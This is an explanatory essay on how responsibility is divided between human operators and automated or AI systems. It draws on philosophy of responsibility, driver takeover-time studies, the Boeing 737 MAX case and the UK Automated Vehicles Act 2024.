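# Dividing responsibility between human operators and AI systems by capacity and context

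## Operators, automated systems and the kinds of responsibility

Many machines now do work that a person still has to watch, approve or finish. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a journey, software flags suspicious areas on medical scans, and some cars steer and brake by themselves until they meet conditions they cannot handle. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or can take over from such a system while it runs. When person and machine together cause harm, courts, employers and the public have to decide how much responsibility belongs to the operator and how much to the people who designed, sold or deployed the machine. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have proposed ways to divide it, and many of these proposals begin with what the operator was able to do in the situation.

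Suppose a woman is travelling on a motorway at 110 kilometres an hour while an automated system steers and brakes. The manufacturer's instructions allow her to read as long as she takes back control when the car signals. The sensors are late to detect a lorry that has broken down in her lane, and the car sounds a takeover request only four seconds before impact. A takeover request is a demand that the operator resume control (the British legal term is "transition demand"). She looks up from her book, finds the wheel and brakes, but still hits the lorry and injures its driver.

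At that speed the car covers about 120 metres in four seconds. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 60 metres, so she had about two seconds to drop the book, understand the scene and press the pedal. Whether she could have done so depends on her capacity. An operator's capacity is what they can do in a given situation, with the time, information, skill and attention available and with working controls. Experimenters can measure much of this.

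What her role required is a separate matter. A role duty comes from law, an employer or a manufacturer's instructions, and her instructions were to respond to the signal. A third matter is what a reasonable driver, meaning a suitably competent and careful one, would have done in her circumstances, with four seconds and permission to read.

The answers can differ. If the driver had four seconds, she may have breached a duty that hardly anyone could have met. If she had twelve seconds and spent most of them finishing her page, she had both the capacity and the duty to act, and a careful driver would have done so. If she were a rally driver, she could perhaps have steered through a narrow gap on the hard shoulder, but no instruction required that of her and a reasonable driver would not have tried.

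### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several senses of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility* (2014). The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew (role responsibility). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, despite rumours that he was insane (capacity responsibility). Courts found him criminally responsible for negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths. The captain always maintained that winter storms were responsible, which makes sense only if "responsible" is meant causally.

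Hart used "role" loosely. Boxer notes that two friends on a mountain each take on a role when they agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. So a driver can take on a role by switching on a system whose instructions require her to respond to its signals.

Hart's capacity responsibility is broader than the capacity at issue in the two seconds before the crash. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, describes it as the general ability to understand the considerations that bear on an action and the general ability to direct one's own behaviour. The woman on the motorway, who was sane and sober, had both abilities but may not have had time to use them.

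Her causal responsibility is less clear than it looks. If nobody could have stopped the car in two seconds, she could not have prevented it from hitting the lorry, though quicker braking might have made the collision less severe. Even a clear causal link would not settle whether she was at fault. In *Responsibility*, Tognazzini (2013) gives the example of a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The guest caused the breakage, but whether he should pay or deserves the host's anger depends on details such as whether he did it on purpose. Tognazzini reports that, on the most common view, being morally responsible means being an appropriate target of attitudes like resentment and gratitude. Legal responsibility concerns what the state can force someone to remedy. Liability, a narrower form of it, is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. A manufacturer might owe the lorry driver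 compensation even if nobody there deserves resentment.

These judgments also influence one another. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2011) distinguishes six kinds of responsibility and maps the relations between them. In the outline by the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), judgments about capacity influence judgments about cause and role, which support a judgment about responsibility for the outcome. That judgment, together with one about the person's character, supports a judgment about liability. Whether the woman must pay can therefore depend on what she was able to do in two seconds.

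### Arrangements between person and machine

How much the operator could affect depends on how the work is arranged. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) suggests looking at what happens when the operator does nothing.

When a machine gives advice, the person still makes the decision. A judge may look at a software-generated risk score before deciding on parole, but there is no ruling until the judge makes one. When a machine needs approval, it prepares the action and waits, as when a car changes lanes only after the driver confirms. In both arrangements, the process stops if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux compare the person's position to a gate.

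When an operator supervises a system and has the power to stop it, the system instead keeps running unless the operator intervenes. Warehouse robots, for example, pick and carry by themselves while a safety operator watches a dashboard. This difference is easy to miss on the usual scales of automation, which rank systems by how much authority the machine has. On one influential ten-level scale, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the operator falls asleep, the process stops at level five but continues unchecked at level six.

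The motorway case is an example of takeover on request. The machine does the whole task, possibly with nobody watching, until it reaches a limit, and then the whole task passes to the operator. Designers decide when the car signals for a takeover and what it does if no one responds; some cars slow to a stop. The operator has little say in either decision and may have to take over without knowing what is happening on the road.

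One person can occupy several of these positions in the same car. Baum and Laux describe a driver who must confirm lane changes, can overrule the car's choice of route, and cannot realistically intervene in emergency braking because it happens too fast, though she might adjust its sensitivity beforehand. For such a car, asking whether there was "a human in the loop" is useful only if the question specifies a function.

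Holding a position also does not give someone the means to use it. A clerk who must click "approve" on every decision but exercises no judgment is necessary to the process without overseeing it. An operator can also have the ability to act without the authority, meaning permission to do things such as stop or overrule the system. A factory inspector who must keep faulty parts from leaving the building but may not halt the line has a duty without the authority to carry it out. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, discuss this mismatch as "responsibility-authority double binds". The woman on the motorway had the reverse problem, because she had every right to brake but perhaps no time to do it. Douer and Meyer also describe a case in which an operator has full authority to override the machine but still changes little,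 because chance events in the machine or its surroundings largely determine the outcome.

### Before and after, should and do

The word "responsibility" often covers both the duties someone has before an accident and having to answer for it afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that someone who says the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine is talking about an obligation, which is different from being accountable for a past action. Similarly, a manual that states "the driver remains responsible at all times" assigns a duty, but it does not establish that the driver will be at fault in every crash.

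Causal responsibility is split in a similar way. Douer and Meyer distinguish a person's contribution to one known outcome from the average contribution that person will make over many future events. An engineer comparing two warning systems needs the average, while a court needs the contribution to the event it is judging. The two can differ sharply. An inspector whose decisions rarely change a result may have determined the result on the day a faulty part got through. Formulas for dividing responsibility therefore fall into two groups, whose results are not interchangeable.

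Models of responsibility can also be normative or descriptive. A normative model sets out how an operator should act, or how others should divide the blame. A descriptive model predicts how operators behave, or whom people blame. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) is descriptive. It studied how morally responsible participants felt while overseeing an AI system, especially when the decision support was wrong. The support limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible interventions. Ratings of the AI's and the developer's responsibility stayed the same across the groups, so having fewer options did not lead participants to assign more responsibility to the developer. Whether they should have done so is a normative question, and an overseer with only one permitted option has a strong case that they should.

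Philosophers have met a more general form of this problem. P. F. Strawson explained moral responsibility through the practice of holding one another responsible. Tognazzini reports that most philosophers now think this confuses being held responsible with being responsible. Even a unanimous jury, for example, can hold someone responsible unfairly. Still, normative models need descriptive facts about how people behave, because a standard of care that careful people regularly fail to meet is a poor standard. Some researchers combine normative and descriptive elements in a benchmark operator, an explicit model of reasonable or optimal human action, and compare a real operator's conduct with it.

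### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

A division of responsibility can fail by leaving no one responsible for a harm. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. A person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have alternatives to choose from. Instructions and shared understanding determine who has control of an ordinary machine. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

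Machines that learn make responsibility harder to assign. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how easy each stretch was, and uses them to choose its path. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the technician on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the choice of path depended on data the vehicle collected after landing. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

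Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns, the less they can predict what it will do. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Requiring human approval for each strike would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects the speed of combat to push people out of the decision. He also doubts that approval does much to settle who is responsible when a pilot relies on an AI system that wrongly identifies an aircraft as friend or foe.

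*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) holds that a gap exists only when the responsibility that leading theories can assign differs from the amount that robust intuitions demand. A storm that destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution leaves no gap, even if the owner wants someone to blame. By that test, the lost Mars vehicle is a weak example of a gap and the bombed soldiers are a strong one. Other philosophers are more sceptical. Marc Champagne cites Tigard, who denies that the problem exists, and Königs, who accepts that robots create gaps but thinks they are harmless. Champagne disputes Königs's compromise.

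The motorway crash is less puzzling than either example. If nobody could have braked in two seconds, the woman has a good excuse. But engineers chose the sensors and the length of the warning, and someone at the company approved instructions that let her read. Her excuse is a reason to examine their decisions, and a responsibility gap remains only if they too lacked the control or knowledge to do better.

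The opposite error is to hold only the operator responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to control, which protects the technological system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the newspapers' account left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running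 despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, is closer to the motorway case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so if the handover then fails, the failure counts as the pilot's. By the same reasoning, the woman on the motorway would be at fault if four seconds met the specification. The pilots' case is harder to judge, though, because on Elish's account they had enough time to recover. Two of the three, however, had little experience of flying without heavy automation.

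Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press coverage blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story became public only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians had no sign of the fault except their patients' pain. By contrast, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later a federal preliminary report described software that had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and automatic braking that was switched off. Elish picked these accidents to illustrate a pattern in public blame, so they cannot show how common the pattern is or how often courts follow it.

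The concern has since moved to other kinds of work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's recommendation of harmful drugs. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes an operator who approves a triage category they have no way to check.

It is easy to avoid one of these errors by committing the other. If whoever is at the controls is always responsible for the result, there are no gaps in responsibility. Sparrow considers that rule for commanding officers and objects that it would sometimes mean punishing them for actions they could not control. If partial control is always an excuse, the nurse is excused, but so is the driver who had twelve seconds to respond and finished her page instead.

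## What an operator is able to do in the time available

The woman on the motorway had about two seconds to start braking. Researchers have timed thousands of drivers in roughly her position, so there is evidence on whether two seconds are enough. But a reaction time covers several tasks that fail for different reasons: noticing that something needs attention, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and checking whether the action is working.

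### The steps of a response

To notice a problem, an operator needs a signal and enough spare attention to register it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate preconditions, because a cue can be missing or late, and an operator who is looking elsewhere can miss one in plain view. If a silent light had come on in the dashboard, the woman would probably have missed it because she was looking at a page.

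A driver who gets only an alarm knows only that she must take over. To understand the situation, she also needs to know how far away the lorry ahead is, how fast she is going and where the other cars are, and to have some idea of what the automation is still doing. She could get this wrong even when fully alert, for instance by thinking the stationary lorry is moving slowly.

She then has to choose among the actions she knows about. Braking is simple, but steering round the lorry means checking the next lane first. People who judge an accident afterwards can easily forget to allow time for this choice. That time mattered in the investigation of Flight 1549, the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009.

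To act, an operator needs free hands and feet, skill, authority and working controls. Acting can take longer than thinking, and *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the request to take over. Controls can also be useless. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button. An override that is available for a split second may be almost as useless.

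Finally, the operator has to see the effect of the intervention, because a first attempt may be too weak or wrong. A driver who brakes feels the car slow almost at once, but an official who corrects a software decision about someone's benefits might wait weeks to find out whether the correction went through.

### How long drivers take

The 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from the request to take over (or from the dangerous event, if there was no request) to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

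Circumstances explain much of that range. In experiments that directly compared two conditions, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, and a driver's first takeover took a second longer than the next. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though few studies tested this. Age made no clear difference.

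Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to resume control when they had a longer warning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less motivation to respond quickly, rather than less ability, so people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats. A slow takeover is therefore weak evidence that a driver couldn't have responded faster. Someone who used six seconds of a twelve-second warning might have managed in two, and times from urgent situations are a better guide to what drivers can do.

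Other features of the data make drivers look faster than they would be on an ordinary journey. In most of the studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so they had practice and could expect another request, whereas a commuter might go months without one. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, which could instead make drivers look slower, since a driver who knows nobody can get hurt has less reason to hurry.

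### Working out a time budget

An average cannot show how many drivers would respond in time. That depends on the whole distribution, and takeover times bunch together at the fast end with a long tail of slow responses. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. If the median time is *m* and the standard deviation of the logarithms is σ, the share of drivers in control within *t* seconds is

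Φ((ln *t* − ln *m*) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Both parameters can be estimated roughly from the meta-analysis. In the 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, the mean was 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal distribution that ratio equals e^(σ²/2), so σ is about 0.48. The meta-analysis's statistical model predicts a mean of 2.71 seconds for a driver who is looking at a handheld device and hears an urgent request, which implies a median of 2.41 seconds. The plain average for handheld devices, which includes less urgent situations, is 3.61 seconds and implies a median of 3.21. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical slower group, perhaps drowsy drivers. All the percentages are illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues analysed group averages, not individual drivers' times.

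| Drivers | Median | In control within 2 s | Within 4 s | Within 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld device, urgent request | 2.41 s | 35% | 85% | over 99% |
| Handheld device, all situations | 3.21 s | 16% | 68% | 99% |
| Supposed slower group | 5 s | 3% | 32% | 92% |

On these figures, 85% of drivers are in control by the end of a four-second warning. But the woman had to brake within about two seconds to miss the lorry, and roughly a third of drivers at best would have done so. This estimate is generous because some studies stop timing when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way, and full braking comes later. With a twelve-second warning she would have had ten seconds to act, which is enough for nearly everyone in the first two rows.

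The table also shows how averages mislead. From the first row to the second, the median rises by only 0.8 seconds, but the share of drivers not in control after four seconds more than doubles, from 15% to 32%. Zhang and colleagues note that collisions depend on these slow responses, not on the mean. They add that some accidents will involve extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that experiments with alert volunteers reveal very little about such drivers. They therefore decline to recommend a safe time budget. A regulator setting a legal minimum takeover period still has to choose one, which means deciding how many slow drivers to allow for.

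### After the driver takes over

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads to study what happens after a driver first touches the pedal. The cars steered and controlled their speed while the driver supervised. Many takeovers began without a request, so the data cannot be used to calculate a reaction time to compare with the simulator studies.

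Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. Among those that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases, with a median lead of 0.08 seconds. This is partly because pressing the brake commonly disengages the system. A log showing manual control at the moment of a crash is therefore weak evidence of who was driving when the danger arose.

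The danger often grew after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

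The drivers may still have been responding adequately, because time to collision can keep falling even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c* and the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. A deceleration of *c*²/2*s* is just enough to avoid a collision, but the time to collision starts to rise only when the deceleration exceeds twice that, *c*²/*s*. The data also cannot show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and they may not be typical drivers.

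A prompt takeover can still end in a crash. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in a simulator study, *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*. Their 41 drivers, aged 20 to 35, each completed 32 takeovers in a real car cockpit surrounded by projected traffic. The car approached roadworks at 100 kilometres an hour and gave between four and ten seconds' warning. Depending on the trial, the driver was watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book. The driver then had to slow down and move into a lane with other traffic to get past the roadworks.

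Sun and colleagues examined 200 collisions, which they give as 57.3% of the total. That implies about 350 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or more than one in four. The scenario was hard, so the rate should not be applied to real motorways. In one collision, the driver had eight seconds' warning and braked after about one second, which would be an excellent result in the meta-analysis. The car was then about 190 metres from the roadworks. The driver stayed in the lane, then moved right and collided with a car approaching from behind, 9.4 seconds after taking over. The driver had noticed and braked quickly, but seems to have misjudged the traffic in the next lane.

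To predict such failures, Sun and colleagues built a simulated driver with human limits. It misjudges distances, especially to faraway objects, and gives extra weight to things approaching fast. Its actions can lag its decisions by up to two seconds. As a real takeover unfolds, the program searches for the limits that best reproduce the last half second of driving, then simulates the next three seconds. It predicted 89.5% of the 200 collisions at least half a second before impact. A version without the human limits, which approximates a rational driver, predicted 41.5%. Two seconds before impact, the figures were 58.5% and zero.

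An idealised driver is evidently a poor guide to what real drivers will do just after a takeover. But this test used only takeovers that ended in a collision, so it does not show how often the program would raise a false alarm about a driver who was coping. Sun and colleagues also compared the inferred limits with eye-tracking data and found that the two often changed together. The comparison was lenient because any overlap in time counted as a match, and one rule alone classed about 35% of gaze measurements as abnormal, so some matches would occur by chance. A court could not yet use the program's estimate of a driver's delay as proof that the driver could not have reacted sooner.

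### Losing attention

All of these times come from people who were awake and knew that they might have to act. Many operators instead spend hours watching a system that almost never goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they cannot sustain vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events.

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) models one way attention drifts. While a driver looks at a screen inside the car, uncertainty about the road builds up until looking back is worth more than continuing with the screen. If the car keeps itself in its lane, the driver has learned to tolerate more uncertainty, so the glances away from the road get longer. The model reproduced this pattern in data from real drivers. In the model, the longer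 glances are a sensible adaptation to the driver's goals and limits, but they may still be unsafe.

Reliable automation can have a similar effect over months. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational for operators to turn to other tasks when a system works well. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Operators also see fewer faults when a system is better, so they get less practice at catching them.

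An inattentive operator may not be to blame for a lapse, even if they seem the obvious person to hold responsible. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. If the job is like that, the lapse reflects a limit on capacity, and an employer could have predicted that it would happen, though not when. An operator who picks up a phone against instructions, however, has made a choice. Many real lapses will fall somewhere between the two, and the best evidence may be how other people perform on the same shift. Employers can also change the job, and Sterz and colleagues suggest training operators on deliberate faults and using software to select the cases that most need a person's review.

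### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues generalise from such cases to four conditions that an overseer must meet. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through, which severe lack of sleep or a seizure can take away. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means the overseer must want to reduce the risk. Someone who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately marks down applicants of colour may satisfy the first three conditions, but their oversight is not effective.

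In this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. The driver who had twelve seconds and finished her page had power, knowledge and self-control. She was responsible for avoiding the collision but lacked the right intention. With four seconds' warning, the time pressure probably deprived her of both knowledge and power. She might still have been responsible for the force of the collision, if she could have braked sooner.

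Hart's drunken captain is a harder case. If he was too drunk to steer when the ship went down, he lacked self-control, and a test applied only to that moment would excuse him. The conditions also have to apply to his earlier decision to drink, just as they have to apply to an exhausted driver's decision to set out before falling asleep at the wheel.

Sterz and colleagues treat each condition as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. This leaves many cases open, because most disputes concern operators who had some power and some knowledge. In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less causal connection to a drone crash, which fits the theory. But an operator's own impression is not a safe measure of how far the conditions are met, because an operator can feel in control of a button that does nothing.

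Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into a more practical list. For monitoring, they ask whether the information is available and whether the overseer can detect it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances. They warn that where these are missing, people may have only an illusion of control.

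Their framework also covers people other than the one on duty. A radiologist can correct one faulty report within minutes, while a developer who studies months of results may notice that the software has become less accurate. The radiologist is not at fault for failing to stop that decline if they could not have seen it. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. These trials helped people document who does what, but they did not measure whether oversight prevented more harm.

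An operator's willingness to do the job well depends partly on the work itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions and adds ideas from research on work design. Interface designers cannot stop a malicious overseer, but they can make the work more satisfying and its contribution more visible, which may encourage people to take it seriously.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

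Designers have to make assumptions about what operators can do, and one such assumption failed badly in aviation. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing followed a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guideline and assumed that pilots would respond to a failure within four seconds, according to HeraldNet's *Panel reveals Boeing memos, calls on Muilenburg to resign*. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes this assumption as one reason Boeing classified an MCAS failure as "major", which is less severe than "catastrophic".

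CBS News, citing an investigation by staff of a US House committee, reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and allowed it to operate in more conditions, but Aviation Week reports that the company did not repeat its safety assessments for the new version.

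MCAS was a key factor in the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. The crews had to deal with several alarms at once. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed, although Boeing expected them to cope if it malfunctioned. So the assumed four seconds had to be enough for pilots to notice the problem among the alarms and work out how an unfamiliar system behaved.

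After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to revise the flight manual's instructions for a runaway stabilizer, a fault in which the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch moves when it should not. The order gave pilots a procedure but did not mention MCAS by name. Polek (2019) reports in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* that when FAA officials estimated the remaining risk, they concluded that 99 of 100 crews could respond successfully within ten seconds, but still projected as many as 15 more crashes. The two figures are compatible because, if one crew in 100 fails, 1,500 malfunctions are enough to cause 15 crashes.

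In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, made seven recommendations to the FAA in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. It recommended that Boeing reassess how pilots would recognise and respond to failures, taking into account every cockpit alert that might go off. Where its assumptions about pilots did not hold, Boeing should improve the design, the procedures or the training. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) lists further recommendations to extend these reviews to most other passenger planes and to develop better methods of testing assumptions about pilots.

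The NTSB found that the crews did not respond as the designers had assumed. This is a criticism of the certification process and does not settle whether the pilots made mistakes. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the board's chairman stressed that the document did not analyse the pilots' actions.

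## What law and role require of an operator

Boeing's four-second figure was an assumption about pilots and placed no legal duty on them, but a time limit in traffic law can help define a duty. Under Britain's planned rules for self-driving cars, the person in the driving seat is not responsible for the driving until the time allowed by a takeover request runs out, and generally is responsible after that. The length of the warning is therefore part of her duty, and a warning that is too short could give her a duty she cannot meet.

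The rules are in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers England, Wales and Scotland. Its provisions on the person in the driving seat did not take effect when it received Royal Assent in May 2024, and the government cannot authorise any car under it until a statement of safety principles is in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (July 2026), a law firm's summary, reported that the statement was still a draft and that much of the Act depended on secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make later. The government was aiming to have regulations in place from the second half of 2027, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched*. To apply the Act to the woman on the motorway, we have to imagine her a few years from now, in a car that the government has authorised.

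### Who answers for the driving

A car passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody is controlling it or monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". That rules out any system that relies on a person to catch its mistakes. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or individual with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, and how a person switches the feature on and off.

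Some self-driving features need someone on board who can take over. A person who switches one on becomes the "user-in-charge", who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives her immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as running a red light.

The Act treats the event as a "traffic infraction" by the vehicle, meaning something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person did it. The company does not become the offender in her place, but the government can act against the authorisation because of the infraction. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists possible sanctions, including fines, orders to put things right and withdrawal of the authorisation. A company can be prosecuted if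 it misleads regulators about safety.

This fills part of the responsibility gap that worried Matthias, because the company has to answer for the car even if none of its engineers was careless. But it does not identify a person to blame. On Da Silva's account, a gap would remain if people had a robust intuition that someone must be to blame, as they might after a death.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays people injured by an insured automated vehicle that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured lorry driver would not have to wait for a court to decide whether the woman or the manufacturer was at fault.

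The table follows a journey in which the car needs to hand over. "Company" means that the authorised entity answers, through regulatory sanctions.

| Stage | What the person has to do | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Feature engaged | Stay awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat | Company |
| Takeover request begins | Prepare and take control before the period ends | Company |
| Person takes control within the period | Drive carefully and competently | Person, unless an offence results from what the car did earlier and not from poor driving on her part |
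| Period ends without a response | Take control at once | Person, if the request met the legal requirements |
| Car fails to deal safely with the lack of response | Take control at once | Company |

### Duties while the car drives itself

According to the Department for Transport, a user-in-charge must be awake, stay in the driving seat and be able to start driving within the time the car allows. She also needs a valid licence and must be within the usual limits for alcohol and drugs. Her immunity covers the manner of driving but not her own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge commits an offence even if the car drives perfectly. This deals with the difficulty raised by Hart's sea captain, because the law applies to the decision to travel drunk, whether or not an emergency later reveals the effects of the drink.

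She may look away from the road. She can use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when a takeover request begins, but not a mobile phone. This distinction fits the evidence that handheld devices slow people down, though holding a book presumably does too. The Department has asked whether to lift any existing bans on other activities, and what evidence there is that people can safely resume driving afterwards.

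The law still treats her as the driver for purposes other than the manner of driving. She commits an offence if she sets off in a car that a competent and careful user would see is obviously unsafe when she engages the feature, but not if a sensor fails without warning halfway through the journey. If she climbs into the back seat and leaves nobody in a position to take control, she commits a separate offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone during that time.

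The immunity has four exceptions. If she voluntarily leaves the car where it is parked illegally, she is liable for the parking offence. She is also liable if the car enters a toll road or charging zone and nobody pays. She loses protection if the car drives itself outside its authorised area or conditions because she deliberately interfered with its equipment or knew that someone else had. The immunity also ends when the time allowed for a valid takeover request runs out.

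A passenger reading a book can still control parking, tolls and tampering, so those exceptions place little burden on her. The Act also allows for what she can know. She keeps her immunity if a software fault makes the car engage itself in the wrong place, or if the government has suspended the authorisation and she could not reasonably have been expected to know.

### When the car hands back control

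The Act gives the person a "transition period" in which to respond to a takeover request. During that period the car must continue to drive safely and legally, and the company is still responsible for how it drives. The car signals the person again when the period ends.

Suppose the woman gets her four seconds, takes the wheel after two and a half, brakes and hits the lorry. She is now the driver, but section 47 may still protect her. It applies if the offence results from something the car did while she was user-in-charge, and not also from her own driving falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. The car brought her to within a few dozen metres of a stationary lorry, so if she then braked as promptly as could be expected of someone who had been permitted to read, she has committed no driving offence.

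The Department for Transport summarises the rule slightly differently, saying that the immunity applies where careful and competent driving could not have avoided the offence. On the rough estimate from the takeover experiments, about a third of drivers would have braked in time to miss the lorry. Some careful drivers would therefore have avoided the collision, so on a strict reading of the summary she would lose her protection. The Act is more generous, because a driver who reacts at an ordinary speed does not fall below the standard merely because others are quicker. The Act also protects a driver who was careless after the handover if her carelessness made no difference to the offence.

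If she doesn't respond at all, her immunity ends with the transition period, but only if the car issued the request "in accordance with authorisation requirements". Those requirements must be designed to give the user enough time to prepare and take control. If the regulations set the minimum at ten seconds, a four-second request would not end her immunity. The law thus accounts for a driver's capacity mainly through the rules for the request, and much less through an assessment of what this particular driver could have done.

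A driver with a good reason for missing a valid request, such as fainting in the third second, still loses her immunity at the end of the period. That does not make her guilty. To convict her of careless driving, prosecutors would have to show that her conduct fell below the required standard, and a faint she had no reason to expect is not careless. The Act also prevents a court from treating her as having caused the car's behaviour when she did not.

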